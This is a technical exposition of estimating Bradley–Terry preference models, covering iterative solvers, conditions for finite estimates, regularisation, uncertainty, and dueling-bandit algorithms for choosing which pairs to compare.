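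Two items are enough to show this. If A beats B three times out of four, Newman's update sets π_A to 3π_B and π_B to π_A/3. If both strengths start at 1, updating A first gives π_A = 3 and then π_B = 1, which is the exact ratio of 3. Updating both at once gives π_A = 3 and π_B = 1/3, a ratio of 9. The next pass returns the ratio to 1, and it keeps alternating between 9 and 1 without converging to 3.

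Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, explain when this happens. They calculated the factor by which each pass multiplies the error once the estimate is close to the solution. These are their factors for simulated data on 500 items, with 100 comparisons of each compared pair and the wider of two spreads of strengths:

| Who meets whom | Zermelo, all at once | Zermelo, one at a time | Newman, all at once | Newman, one at a time |
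|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two items equally often | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.376 | 0.149 |
| Mostly items in the same group | 0.927 | 0.910 | 0.837 | 0.707 |
| Mostly items in opposite groups | 0.838 | 0.836 | 0.829 | 0.128 |

Each extra decimal digit takes about 14 passes if every pass multiplies the error by 0.85, but little more than one if the factor is 0.15. When items are mostly compared with members of the opposite group, almost all of the advantage of Newman's method comes from updating one item at a time. In the well-mixed case, the rearrangement alone also helps a great deal, so updating one item at a time explains only part of the advantage.

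If items in two groups are compared only with items in the other group, as when students answer test questions, the all-at-once factor is exactly 1 for the results expected under the Bradley–Terry model, and the method can oscillate as in the two-item example. In a harder test, Han and colleagues arranged 20 items in a ring in which each item beat only the next one. The all-at-once version diverged, while the one-at-a-time version converged faster than Zermelo's method.

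This fits with Newman's proof of convergence, which shows that updating one strength while holding the others fixed never lowers the likelihood. The proof doesn't cover simultaneous updates. The order of items within a pass can also matter. In a simulated two-group problem, Newman's method was about 17 times faster than Zermelo's when the algorithm went through one group and then the other, but only 7 times faster when the order was random.

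### Strengths from a random walk

Newman's form of the condition also describes a random walk between items. The walker moves from i to j at the rate wⱼᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), so it tends to leave an item for those that have beaten it. If πᵢ is the long-run share of time spent at i, the left side of the condition is the flow of visits into i and the right side is the flow out. Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Fast and Accurate Inference of Plackett–Luce Models*, use this equivalence to express the maximum-likelihood estimate as the walk's long-run distribution, called the stationary distribution of a Markov chain.

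The rates depend on the unknown strengths, so an algorithm starts by treating all items as equal. The rate from i to j is then proportional to the number of times j beat i, and the balance equations are linear. For the three items they are

3π_A = 3π_B + 2π_C, 4π_B = π_A + 3π_C and 5π_C = 2π_A + π_B,

with the solution 17 : 11 : 9. This puts A above C by log(17/9), or 0.64, quite close to the maximum-likelihood value of 0.69. Methods of this kind are called spectral because the stationary distribution is an eigenvector of the matrix of rates.

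Stopping here gives a quick approximation. To reach the maximum-likelihood estimate, the algorithm puts 17, 11 and 9 back into the rates and solves again. This second round gives a gap of 0.71, and a third gives 0.69. When the strengths stop changing, they satisfy the original condition. Maystre and Grossglauser proved that these repeated rounds converge to the maximum-likelihood estimate.

Solving the linear equations exactly would take a lot of computation when there are many items, but simulating the flow from one distribution to the next needs only the compared pairs. The simulation can be slow if the walk keeps staying at the same items. Fang and colleagues describe a later method that addresses this by rescaling the chain. They also report a theoretical result that two rounds with suitable weights can be as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples. Further rounds may then add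 little precision, even though they change the estimates.

The repeated method can also be part of a larger one. *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2023) fits several groups of judges with different preferences and reruns a weighted version of the walk for each group.

### What determines the number of passes

For models with one strength per item, the matrix Σzzᵀ describes the comparison graph. Its smallest eigenvalue is zero, because adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction. Its second-smallest eigenvalue, a, measures how well the graph is connected. Let D be the largest number of comparisons involving any one item. Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2019), in *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data*, proved that gradient descent with step size 2/D reaches an error of ε in the log-loss after on the order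 of

(D/a) · log(1/ε)

steps. They proved the same bound for Zermelo's method, up to a constant that depends on how large the rewards can be.

For 100 items, the ratio D/a is 0.99 when people compare every pair equally often, and about 507 when they compare each item only with its two neighbours in a ring. In the ring, information about a strong item has to pass through dozens of others before it affects the estimates on the far side.

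Algorithms whose convergence rates are equal up to a constant can still have different running times. Fang and colleagues compared the algorithms on simulated data and on records of tennis matches, monkey conflicts and algebra exercises. Newman's method took the fewest passes on all four datasets. Zermelo's method was much faster than gradient descent on the three real datasets, but gradient descent was fairly competitive on the simulated one. The likely reason is that gradient descent uses one step size for all items, and the item with the most comparisons limits how large that step can be. Zermelo's method adjusts each item relative to its own expected wins, so this limit doesn't slow the updates for items with few comparisons.

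### Stochastic gradients and Elo ratings

All these methods read every comparison, or a table of counts, before they finish one pass. Stochastic gradient descent instead picks one comparison at random and updates straight away:

θ ← θ + η(yₜ − σ(zₜ·θ))zₜ.

One update takes only d multiplications, however many comparisons there are. The Elo rating system used in chess is a version of this update, and Fang and colleagues describe it as an online stochastic gradient step for the Bradley–Terry model. After a game, the winner's rating rises by K times the predicted probability that the winner would lose, and the loser's falls by the same amount. The constant K acts as the step size. With K = 20, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has a 76% chance of winning, gains about 5 points from a win and loses about 15 after a loss. On this scale, one unit of reward is about 174 points.

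Updating on a single comparison usually moves the estimate even when it is already at the solution. At the solution of the three-comparison problem, θ = 0.3005, the separate terms (y − σ(zθ))z are about 0.43, −1.29 and 0.87, which cancel only when added together. With η = 0.1, an update on the second comparison alone would move θ from 0.30 to 0.17. A constant step size therefore keeps the estimate fluctuating around the solution. That can suit chess, where players improve and decline, but for a fixed dataset the steps have to shrink over time. Even then, as Vojnovic and colleagues point out, the standard method converges more slowly than linearly, so each extra digit of accuracy takes more work than the last.

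Minibatches are a compromise between computing the gradient from one comparison and computing it from all of them. Averaging over, say, 64 random comparisons reduces the gradient's random error by a factor of eight relative to a single comparison, and the hardware can process them in parallel. With a million comparisons, 15,625 such updates take about as much computation as one step of full gradient descent. Early on, when almost any reasonable direction is an improvement, these updates usually make much more progress than that single step. Near the solution, the noise becomes the main obstacle, and full-data methods have the advantage if there is enough computing power to run them. Guaranteeing accuracy when each comparison is read only once, as it arrives, is a separate problem.

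### Choosing a solver

Existing software reflects these trade-offs. According to Vojnovic and colleagues, the package BradleyTerry2 uses Fisher scoring, which is the same as Newton's method for this model, while BradleyTerryScalable and Choix use Zermelo-type updates. The sizes below are rough guides because the best choice also depends on the hardware and on how well the comparisons connect the items.

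| Items and features | Comparisons | Suitable solver | Cost of one step or pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 features, or as many items with one strength each | Few enough to read repeatedly | Newton's method, with step halving | nd² + d³ |
| Many thousands of features on similar scales | Few enough to read repeatedly | Gradient descent with step 1/L | nd |
| Thousands of items or more, one strength each | Any number, stored as counts | Newman's method, one item at a time | Number of compared pairs |
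| The same, but with all items updated in parallel | Any number, stored as counts | Zermelo's method | Number of compared pairs |
| One strength per item, where an approximation will do | Any number, stored as counts | One round of the spectral method | Number of compared pairs, for each step of the walk |
| Very many features, or a neural network | Too many to read at every step | Minibatch stochastic gradient descent | Batch size times d in the linear model |

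## When is there no finite estimate, and what does regularisation change?

If we change the middle outcome in the three-comparison dataset to a win, no finite θ minimizes the log-loss, which becomes

log(1 + e^(−θ)) + log(1 + e^(−2θ)) + log(1 + e^(−3θ)).

The total is 2.08 at θ = 0, 0.49 at θ = 1 and 0.007 at θ = 5, and it keeps falling towards zero as θ grows. A solver therefore returns whatever value of θ it had reached when it stopped. If that value is 10, the fitted model gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of an answer with one extra example, based on three comparisons.

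### Ford's condition for items

In 1957, L. R. Ford found the exact condition for a finite estimate to exist when each item has its own reward. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) state it in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*: however we split the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every item to every other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that the condition is the same whichever convention fixes the zero point of the rewards.

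To see why the condition is necessary, suppose one group has beaten outsiders but never lost to them. Raising every reward in the group by the same amount makes those wins more probable and doesn't change the probability of any other observed outcome, so a larger increase always fits better. If nobody has compared the group with outsiders, the increase doesn't affect the fit, so the data don't determine the difference in reward between the two.

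The estimate can be infinite even when every item has won and lost. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other once, C and D have done the same, and the only other comparison is a win for A over C. A and B have never lost to C or D, so the estimated gap between the two pairs is infinite. One win for D over B would make all four estimates finite.

Small sets of comparisons often give no finite estimate. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train software-engineering agents partly on rankings of their own attempts at a task, with between one and twenty comparisons per group of attempts. Two attempts and one comparison never give a finite estimate. Three attempts, with one comparison of each pair, give one only if the results form a cycle, and then all three estimated rewards are equal. The researchers include a ridge penalty in their fit, which keeps the estimate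 finite.

### The counterpart for features

Let qₜ be the winner's features minus the loser's in comparison t. Statisticians call the data separated if some nonzero direction v has qₜ·v ≥ 0 for every t, which means that moving θ along v never makes any observed outcome less probable. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, recount a theorem of Albert and Anderson that a finite estimate exists only when the data are not separated. In the original three comparisons, q is 1, −2 and 3, so neither increasing nor decreasing θ meets the condition. After the change, q is 1, 2 and 3, so increasing θ makes every observed outcome more probable.

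Ford's condition is a special case. If v is 1 for the items in a group and 0 for the rest, qₜ·v is +1 when an item in the group beats one outside it and −1 when it loses. Ford's condition requires both to occur.

A single rare feature can separate a large dataset. Suppose 10,000 comparisons include only three in which just one answer contains a safety warning, and the answer with the warning wins all three. The estimated weight on warnings is then infinite, however well the data determine the other weights. If warnings had no effect and each of these three choices were a coin flip, all three would still go the same way one time in four.

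An analyst can check for separation with a linear program that maximizes Σqₜ·v subject to qₜ·v ≥ 0 for every t, with each entry of v between −1 and 1. A maximum above zero means the data are separated.

### Few comparisons and many features

If there are no more comparisons than features and the feature differences are linearly independent, we can solve qₜ·v = 1 for all the comparisons at once, so the data are always separated. Thomas Cover studied larger datasets in which the choices are coin flips, unrelated to the features. Candès and Sur describe his result: in large problems, separation is almost certain with fewer than two comparisons per feature and very unlikely with more. For ten features, Cover's counting formula gives these chances:

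| Comparisons | Chance that there is no finite estimate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 15 | 91% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 3% |
| 40 | 0.05% |

The better the features predict choices, the more likely it is that no finite estimate exists. This is because a finite estimate depends on some choices going against the prediction, and good features leave few of those. Candès and Sur proved that, for normally distributed features, the required number of comparisons per feature rises above two as the features become more informative, and has no upper limit. Their simulations with 4,000 observations closely matched the predicted boundary. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to a broader family of feature distributions and to other link functions.

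For items without features, Bong and Rinaldo use the information matrix at the true rewards to bound the probability that Ford's condition fails. If the matrix's second-smallest eigenvalue is at least 2 log N for N items, that probability is at most 2/√N. With 100 items whose rewards span at most three units, comparing every pair three times is enough for the bound to apply. The bound is then 20%, which is very cautious, since even an item three units below all the others would almost certainly win at least one of its 297 comparisons.

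### The ridge penalty

Adding (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the log-loss gives exactly one finite solution, whatever the outcomes. The proof that a solution exists starts at θ = 0, where every prediction is one half and the penalized loss is n log 2. The log-loss is never negative, so any θ with (λ/2)‖θ‖² above n log 2 has a higher penalized loss than θ = 0. We can therefore ignore everything outside the closed ball of radius √(2n log 2/λ). The penalized loss is continuous, so it has a minimum on that ball.

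There can't be two minima either. The log-loss never curves downwards, and the penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so the total loss curves upwards everywhere. If there were two minima, the point halfway between them would have a lower loss than either, which is a contradiction.

For the three comparisons, the ridge estimates are:

| λ | Original outcomes | All three won |
|---|---|---|
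| 0 | 0.3005 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.2995 | 3.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.291 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 0.227 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.22 |

If the data don't determine θ, only the penalty keeps the estimate finite, so the estimate depends heavily on the penalty weight λ. Otherwise, a small penalty has little effect.

A single comparison with z = 1 that the first answer wins shows why the penalized problem has no closed form. The condition is λθ = 1/(1 + e^θ), and for λ = 1 the solution is about 0.40. If λ is a fraction and we could write either θ or e^θ using whole numbers, arithmetic and roots, the condition would give the other in the same form. But Lindemann proved in 1882 that θ and e^θ can't both have this form unless θ = 0. The condition for all three comparisons leads to the same contradiction. The solvers for the unpenalized problem still work, with λθ added to the gradient and λ to the curvature.

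### The penalty as a prior

Suppose our prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The density of θ is then proportional to exp(−λ‖θ‖²/2). Multiplying it by the likelihood and taking the negative logarithm gives the log-loss plus the ridge penalty, up to a constant, so the ridge estimate is the most probable θ given the prior and the data. Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* use λ = 1. Under that prior, a weight has about a 95% chance of lying between −2 and 2, so one extra example probably changes the odds of winning by a factor of no more than about 7.

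Maximum likelihood amounts to using a flat prior. Newman attributes the infinite estimates to this prior, which puts almost all its weight on very large reward differences. Few people would believe that one more everyday example makes an answer certain to win, and a proper prior reflects this.

### A bound, fictitious results or an early stop

An alternative is to minimize the log-loss only over θ with ‖θ‖ at most B. A minimum always exists, again because the search covers a closed ball. For the original three comparisons, any B above 0.3005 leaves the estimate unchanged, whereas a ridge penalty always moves it. When the first answer wins all three, the estimate equals B, the bound the analyst chose. Bong and Rinaldo object that a suitable cap on each item's reward is rarely known in advance, and the same objection applies to a bound on ‖θ‖.

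Fictitious comparisons may be easier to interpret. Newman assumes that a player's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This prior has the same effect as giving every player one win and one loss against a fictitious average player. Fang and colleagues describe beta-separable priors, a family that corresponds to fictitious data in this way. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the added win and loss an adjustable weight ρ. A chain of wins then connects any two players through the fictitious player, so Ford's condition always holds.

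The same method works for features. For each feature, we add a win and a loss with z equal to 1 in that feature and 0 elsewhere, so no direction can separate the data. With ρ = 1, the all-wins dataset gives θ ≈ 1.15. This penalty behaves like a ridge penalty with λ = ρ/2 near zero, but far from zero it grows in proportion to |θ| instead of θ², so it restrains very large weights less than ridge does.

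Glickman also considers adding δ wins and δ losses to every pair of items. With two items, the estimated gap still has a closed form, log((wins + δ)/(losses + δ)). If A beats B five times out of five, δ = ½ gives a gap of log 11, or about 2.40. A's predicted chance of winning is then 92% instead of 100%.

Early stopping limits the number of gradient descent steps and leaves the log-loss unchanged. On the all-wins dataset, gradient descent from zero with step size 1/3.5 reaches 0.86 after one step, about 1.5 after five and about 3.5 after a hundred. The one-step value is close to the ridge estimate for λ = 1. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) compares the estimates along the gradient descent path with the ridge estimates as λ varies, and proves that matching estimates differ in length by a factor between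 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. This equivalence is rough, since a threefold difference in length would turn a 73% prediction into a 95% one.

They also proved that, with more features than observations and noisy outcomes, stopping training at a well-chosen point gives predicted probabilities that approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. Training to convergence makes the expected log-loss on new data infinite. The stopping times in their proofs depend on the unknown true parameter, so an analyst has to choose one using held-out data.

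### What regularisation costs

Regularisation pulls predictions towards one half. With λ = 1, the fitted probabilities for the original three comparisons fall from 57%, 65% and 71% to 56%, 61% and 66%. The reward scale shrinks by about a quarter, which matters if a later step uses the size of reward differences as well as the order of the rewards.

Ridge shrinks a component of the estimate less when the data determine it more precisely. If the log-loss has curvature h along one of its principal directions near the solution, ridge multiplies the estimate's component in that direction by roughly h/(h + λ). With λ = 1, the factor is about 3/4 for the three comparisons, where h is about 3. A component with h = 100 loses about 1% of its size, while one with h = 0.1 loses about 90%. Because components shrink by different amounts, regularisation can change which answer has the higher reward.

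Glickman's analysis of the 2025 Major League Baseball season shows the size of these effects on a dataset with a finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Glickman used cross-validation to choose ρ = 40, which is equivalent to adding 80 fictitious games to each team's 162 real ones. The estimated gap between the Milwaukee Brewers and the Colorado Rockies fell from 1.37 to 0.89, and Milwaukee's predicted chance of beating Colorado fell from 80% to 71%. The order of the strongest and weakest teams changed little. The 71% figure is probably the better forecast, because the penalty was chosen for how well it predicted games left out of the fit.

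Regularisation also makes the predictions depend on the units of the features, whereas maximum likelihood gives the same predictions in any unit. Suppose the feature in the original three comparisons is length in hundreds of words. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.227 per hundred words. If we record length in thousands of words, the weight has to be ten times larger to have the same effect, so the penalty on it is a hundred times larger and the estimate falls to about 0.010 per hundred words. If we record length in single words, the penalty almost disappears and the estimate returns to 0.3005 per hundred words. Analysts therefore usually put features on a common scale first, but the choice of scale is still an assumption about which effects are likely to be large.

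### Choosing λ

Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the comparisons into parts, such as ten, fit the model to all but one part with each candidate λ, and compute the log-loss on the remaining part without the penalty. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, then choose the λ with the lowest total loss. Glickman points out that the division should match the intended use. For example, if the model has to score answers to new prompts, all comparisons for a prompt belong in the same part.

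Cross-validation can fail badly on small datasets. In the all-wins dataset, every comparison we leave out is another win for the answer with more examples, so the held-out log-loss is lowest at λ = 0, even though a penalty is essential there. On the original dataset, which differs in only one outcome, leave-one-out cross-validation selects an infinite penalty, which gives θ = 0. Glickman suggests looking at the whole curve of held-out scores and, for sparse or nearly separated data, choosing the penalty from expert judgement or a prior.

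Varin and Firth (2024), in *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons*, estimate the variance of the prior from the data. They look at pairs of comparisons that share an item, and count how often that item got the same result in both (c) and how often it won one and lost the other (d). If items differ a lot in quality, the same result is more common. With τ = (c − d)/(c + d) and Thurstone's normal errors, their estimate is

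λ = (1 − 2 sin(πτ/2)) / sin(πτ/2).

λ has a closed form here, even though the rewards don't. If 60% of the pairs agree, τ = 0.2 and λ is about 1.24.

In their simulations with 20 items and few comparisons, maximum likelihood predicted worse on average than a forecast that ignored which items were competing. Ridge with this λ predicted best in every setting they plotted, and cross-validation gave almost identical results but took more computation. The simulated rewards came from the normal distribution that the method assumes, but the results changed little when the rewards had heavier tails.

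A simple calculation suggests what λ should be in theory. With one feature, the maximum-likelihood estimate has a variance of about 1/h around the true value θ*. After shrinkage by h/(h + λ), the mean squared error is

(h + λ²θ*²) / (h + λ)²,

which is smallest at λ = 1/θ*². This value doesn't depend on the number of comparisons, so a fixed λ matters less and less as h grows. Software that averages the log-loss over n comparisons needs a λ that is n times smaller for the same effect. Since θ* is unknown, the formula gives only a sense of scale: if we expect weights of around 0.5, λ should be around 4. Bandit algorithms also use λ to set the width of their confidence sets, so their theory may call for a different value.

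## How uncertain is the estimate, and which pair should be compared next?

The three comparisons gave an estimate of 0.30 units of reward for each extra example, but another three could easily have given a very different number. The curvature of the log-loss measures this uncertainty, and a learner that selects its own comparisons can use it to choose the next pair.

### The information in one comparison

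At the true θ, the first item wins with probability p = σ(z·θ), and the comparison contributes (p − y)z to the gradient of the log-loss. This contribution averages zero. Its randomness comes only from y, which has variance p(1 − p) = σ′(z·θ), so its covariance matrix is

σ′(z·θ) z zᵀ.

Statisticians call this matrix the Fisher information. It equals the comparison's contribution to the curvature of the log-loss. Summing these matrices over all comparisons, and adding λI if there is a ridge penalty, gives the information matrix H from Newton's method.

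The factor z zᵀ grows with the difference in features, while σ′ shrinks as the difference in reward grows. For a fixed z, the second effect looks like this:

| Reward difference | Chance that the better item wins | σ′ | Comparisons that match one even comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 38 |
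| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5,507 |

With a single feature, a larger z raises the z² factor in the information z²σ′(zθ), but it also increases the reward difference, which lowers σ′(zθ). The information is highest when the reward difference is about 2.4 and the better item wins 92% of the time. If θ is 0.3, the most informative comparison is between answers that differ by eight examples. With several features, two answers can have very different features and still be evenly matched. Under the weights (−0.5, 1) for length and examples, an answer with 400 more words and two more examples than another has the same reward, so comparing them is very informative about the trade-off between length and examples.

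### Standard errors

For the three comparisons, H at the estimate is about 3.01. Close to the solution, the error of the estimate is roughly H⁻¹Σ(y − p)z. The sum has covariance H, so the error has covariance H⁻¹HH⁻¹ = H⁻¹. The standard error is therefore 1/√3.01, or about 0.58, nearly twice the estimate. An approximate 95% interval runs from −0.83 to 1.43, so an extra example could multiply the odds of winning by anything from 0.44 to 4.2. Clearly distinguishing an estimate of 0.30 from zero would take about 14 times as many comparisons of the same kind.

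This interval treats the log-loss as a parabola. We can avoid that by keeping every θ whose log-loss is within 1.92 of the minimum, where 1.92 is half the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The interval then runs from −0.80 to 1.84, reaching further to the right because the log-loss flattens there. Neither interval is very reliable with three comparisons, but some recent bandit algorithms use confidence sets based on the second kind.

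With several features, the standard error of the reward difference between two items is

‖z‖_{H⁻¹} = √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Suppose people have made 100 even comparisons between answers that differ only by one example, and four between answers that differ only by a hundred words. H then has diagonal entries of 25 for examples and 1 for length, and 0 elsewhere. The standard error of the estimated reward difference is 0.2 for one example and 1 for a hundred words. Another comparison on length would reduce its standard error from 1 to 0.89, while another on examples would reduce theirs only from 0.2 to 0.199.

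### Confidence sets without an exact error formula

A bandit algorithm needs a bound on the error that holds in every round, even though earlier outcomes influenced which pairs it chose. In least squares without a penalty, the starting point is an exact formula:

estimate − truth = (Σ xₜxₜᵀ)⁻¹ Σ εₜxₜ,

where εₜ is the random error in each score. For comparisons, let εₜ = yₜ − σ(zₜ·θ*), where θ* is the true parameter. The optimality condition and the mean value theorem give

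θ̂ − θ* = Ȟ⁻¹ Σ εₜzₜ.

The matrix Ȟ has the same form as H, but it uses slopes at points between θ̂ and θ*. Those points depend on the outcomes, and therefore on the same errors that appear in the sum.

In *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions*, Bae and Lee (2026) explain how analysts handle this for logistic bandits, in which the learner shows one item at a time and gets a yes or no. The analysts replace Ȟ with the information matrix at θ*, which leaves a noise term like the one in least squares and a remainder that is small only if θ̂ is close to θ*. Earlier algorithms ensured that θ̂ was close with an initial phase of random choices, which works only if the items vary in every direction of the feature space. Bae and Lee avoid this phase by using some observations to find a starting estimate and the others to take a single Newton step from it.

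The usual result is a confidence ellipsoid, the set of all θ with

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) ≤ β²,

where β is large enough for the set to contain θ* with high probability. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the data carry little information. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if θ* is inside it, the estimated reward difference for any pair is wrong by at most β‖z‖_{H⁻¹}. The learner thus gets an error bar for every possible comparison, including those it has never made.

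### Saturation and the constant κ

Early analyses of dueling bandits measured information with V = Σzzᵀ, which gives a comparison the same weight whether its outcome was a coin flip or almost certain. Moving from V to an error bound requires a lower limit on the slopes. The curvature constant κ, defined as the largest value of 1/σ′ over possible reward differences, provides one, because H is at least V/κ in every direction. If rewards lie between −S and S, differences can be as large as 2S, and

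κ = e^(2S) + 2 + e^(−2S).

κ is 9.5 for S = 1, about 57 for S = 2 and about 22,000 for S = 5. Some papers use the reciprocal of this constant, which is the smallest slope. Saha calls it κ in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, and Bengs and colleagues call it μ. Dividing by the smallest slope in a bound is the same as multiplying by κ as defined here.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, call the underlying problem saturation. Suppose the true reward difference is 9 and the current estimate is 6. The estimate is far off, but it predicts that the better answer wins 99.75% of the time, which is close to the true 99.99%. The worse answer would win about once in 400 comparisons if the estimate were right, and it actually wins about once in 8,100, so it would take many hundreds of comparisons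 to notice the mistake.

In the convention used here, Saha proves that with probability at least 1 − δ, after t comparisons,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_V ≤ (κ/2) √( (d/2) log(1 + 2t/d) + log(1/δ) ).

The factor κ comes from treating every comparison as if it were the least informative possible. With 100 even comparisons and z = 1, the sum Σεz has a standard deviation of 5 and H is 25, so the typical error is 0.2. If we replace H with V/κ and κ is 22,000, the same calculation gives 1,100.

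Keeping each comparison's own slope avoids this. According to Zhang and colleagues, Faury and colleagues did so for logistic bandits in 2020 and obtained a regret bound of order d√T + κd², in which κ no longer multiplies √T. In 2025, Di and colleagues gave a method for linear dueling bandits that weights comparisons by estimated slopes.

### Rules for choosing the next pair

Saha and Gopalan point out that a comparison fits the standard generalized linear bandit framework, with z as the features of a single option and a win as its payoff. This helps with estimating θ but gives a poor rule for choosing pairs. Saha notes that an algorithm that maximized the chance of a win would keep showing the best item against the worst. Always choosing the most uncertain pair would also be a mistake, because the learner would keep showing bad items after it had enough data to identify them as bad.

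Saha's first algorithm, MaxInP (Maximum-Informative-Pair), restricts the search for uncertain pairs to items that could still be the best.

1. Compare random pairs until V has some information in every direction.
2. Refit θ̂ to all the comparisons.
3. Keep an item x if θ̂·(x − x′) + η‖x − x′‖_{V⁻¹} is positive for every other item x′. This means that x could plausibly beat each of them.
4. From the remaining items, show the pair with the largest ‖x − x′‖_{V⁻¹}, then add the result to the record and return to step 2.

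The multiplier η is the right-hand side of Saha's error bound, so it contains κ. If the bound holds, the best item is never removed. Any other remaining item has an estimated reward less than one error bar below the best item's, and that estimate may be wrong by up to one error bar, so the item is at most two error bars worse. The pair being compared has the widest error bar of all remaining pairs, so the regret in each round is at most 2η times that pair's uncertainty. Each comparison reduces the uncertainty in its own direction, and over T rounds the uncertainties add up to about √(dT). Since η is of order κ√d, total regret is of order κd√T.

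CoLSTIM, by Bengs and colleagues, also starts with random pairs and refits θ̂ in each round, but it chooses the two items one after the other.

1. Add random noise to each item's estimated reward, in proportion to how uncertain that reward is, and take the item with the highest total. For the Bradley–Terry model the noise is Gumbel noise, which imitates the way the model says people choose.
2. As the second item, take the x that maximizes θ̂·(x − x₁) + c‖x − x₁‖_{V⁻¹}, where x₁ is the first item. This is a rival with a high estimated reward, a very uncertain one, or both.

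CoLSTIM caps the noise, and the guarantees still hold if the cap is close to zero. The first item is then the current best guess, and the second item provides all the exploration. Choosing a rival for one item is much quicker than examining all pairs. In simulations with 50 items, CoLSTIM took about 7 seconds per run to choose pairs, while MaxInP took about 160. CoLSTIM also had lower regret in all the main scenarios, where MaxInP did only slightly better than choosing pairs at random.

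Ben Yahmed and colleagues' algorithm, GINOP (Generic Informative Optimism), chooses both items in a single step. In each round it does the following.

1. Refit θ̂, and keep as plausible every θ whose log-loss is within β of the minimum.
2. For each pair, compute ω, the largest disagreement between two plausible values of θ about the pair's reward difference. In the linear model, ω is approximately a multiple of ‖x − x′‖_{H⁻¹}.
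3. Show the pair with the largest sum of its two estimated rewards and ω.

An item paired with itself has ω = 0, so the rule favours distinct items until the learner is fairly sure of the best one. The sum in step 3 also controls regret. The chosen pair maximizes this sum, so replacing either item with the best item can't increase it. Applying this to both items and using the error bars shows that their average loss is at most ω.

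For example, suppose the error bars, including multipliers, are 1.0 for A against B, 1.0 for A against C and 1.4 for B against C. Suppose also that all three rules use these error bars and that CoLSTIM adds no noise, so the rules differ only in how they choose the pair.

| Estimated rewards of A, B and C | MaxInP | CoLSTIM | GINOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.0, 0.9 | B and C | A and B | A and B |
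| 1.5, 1.3, 1.25 | B and C | A and B | B and C |

MaxInP does not use the estimated rewards to choose among plausible items. CoLSTIM always includes the item with the highest estimated reward. GINOP leaves that item out only when two other items are nearly as good and comparing them would be more informative.

SI-CDB, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, is closer to CoLSTIM. Its first item is the best guess a. To choose the second, it searches over rivals b and plausible reward functions r for the combination that maximizes 2r(b) − r̂(b) − 2r(a), where r̂ is the current estimate. If the plausible set is an ellipsoid, this chooses the rival with the highest total of estimated reward plus twice the error bar on the difference in reward between b and a. An ellipsoid based on V gives CoLSTIM's form of the rule, and one based on H takes saturation into account.

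### The regret bounds

These bounds leave out constants and logarithms of T. Rewards lie between −S and S, and d is the number of features.

| Algorithm | Leading term | Other terms or costs |
|---|---|---|
| MaxInP | κd√T | Random pairs at the start |
| Saha's second algorithm, which eliminates items in stages | κ√(dT), for a limited number of items | Random pairs at the start, at least of order κ⁴d² |
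| CoLSTIM | κd√T | Random pairs at the start, of order κ²d² |
| CoLSTIM, if the comparisons keep covering all directions well | κ√(dT) | As above |
| SI-CDB | d√(ST) | κ²S²d² |
| GINOP | d√T | κd³ |

Saha's main bounds omit κ because the analysis assumes that items and θ* have length at most 1, which makes κ a moderate constant. The difference between d√T and √(dT) depends mainly on the number of items. Bae and Lee explain that no logistic-bandit algorithm can improve on d√T when there are infinitely many options, but √(dT) is possible when there are few. The stagewise method achieves √(dT) by keeping a separate set of comparisons for each level of precision. Bengs and colleagues left such methods out of their experiments because these methods tend to do badly in simulations.

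GINOP's leading term matches the lower bound of d√T for large sets of items. Direct rewards would give the same order, which bears on whether comparisons are noisier than scores.

### How κ leaves the leading term

The two September 2026 papers, on GINOP and SI-CDB, rely on the same property of dueling bandits. If both items in a pair are nearly the best available, their rewards are close, so the comparison is nearly even and σ′ is close to 1/4. Saturated comparisons occur only in rounds with a large loss, and an improving learner has few such rounds.

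In symbols, let ρ be the average loss of the two items in a round. Their reward difference is at most 2ρ, and the slope of σ′ is never steeper than 1/4, so σ′ is at least 1/4 − ρ/2. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use this to show that the total regret R satisfies

R ≤ a + b√R,

where a is of order d√T and b² is of order κd³. It follows that R is at most 2a + 2b², so κ ends up in a term that grows only logarithmically with T.

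Zhang and colleagues instead divide the rounds into two groups by whether the estimated reward differences are accurate. In accurate rounds the comparison is close to even, and the loss doesn't depend on κ. The number of inaccurate rounds may depend on κ², but it grows only logarithmically with T. Zhang and colleagues also explain that regret has to count both items because a learner could show the best item every time and still learn very little if it always paired that item with a terrible one.

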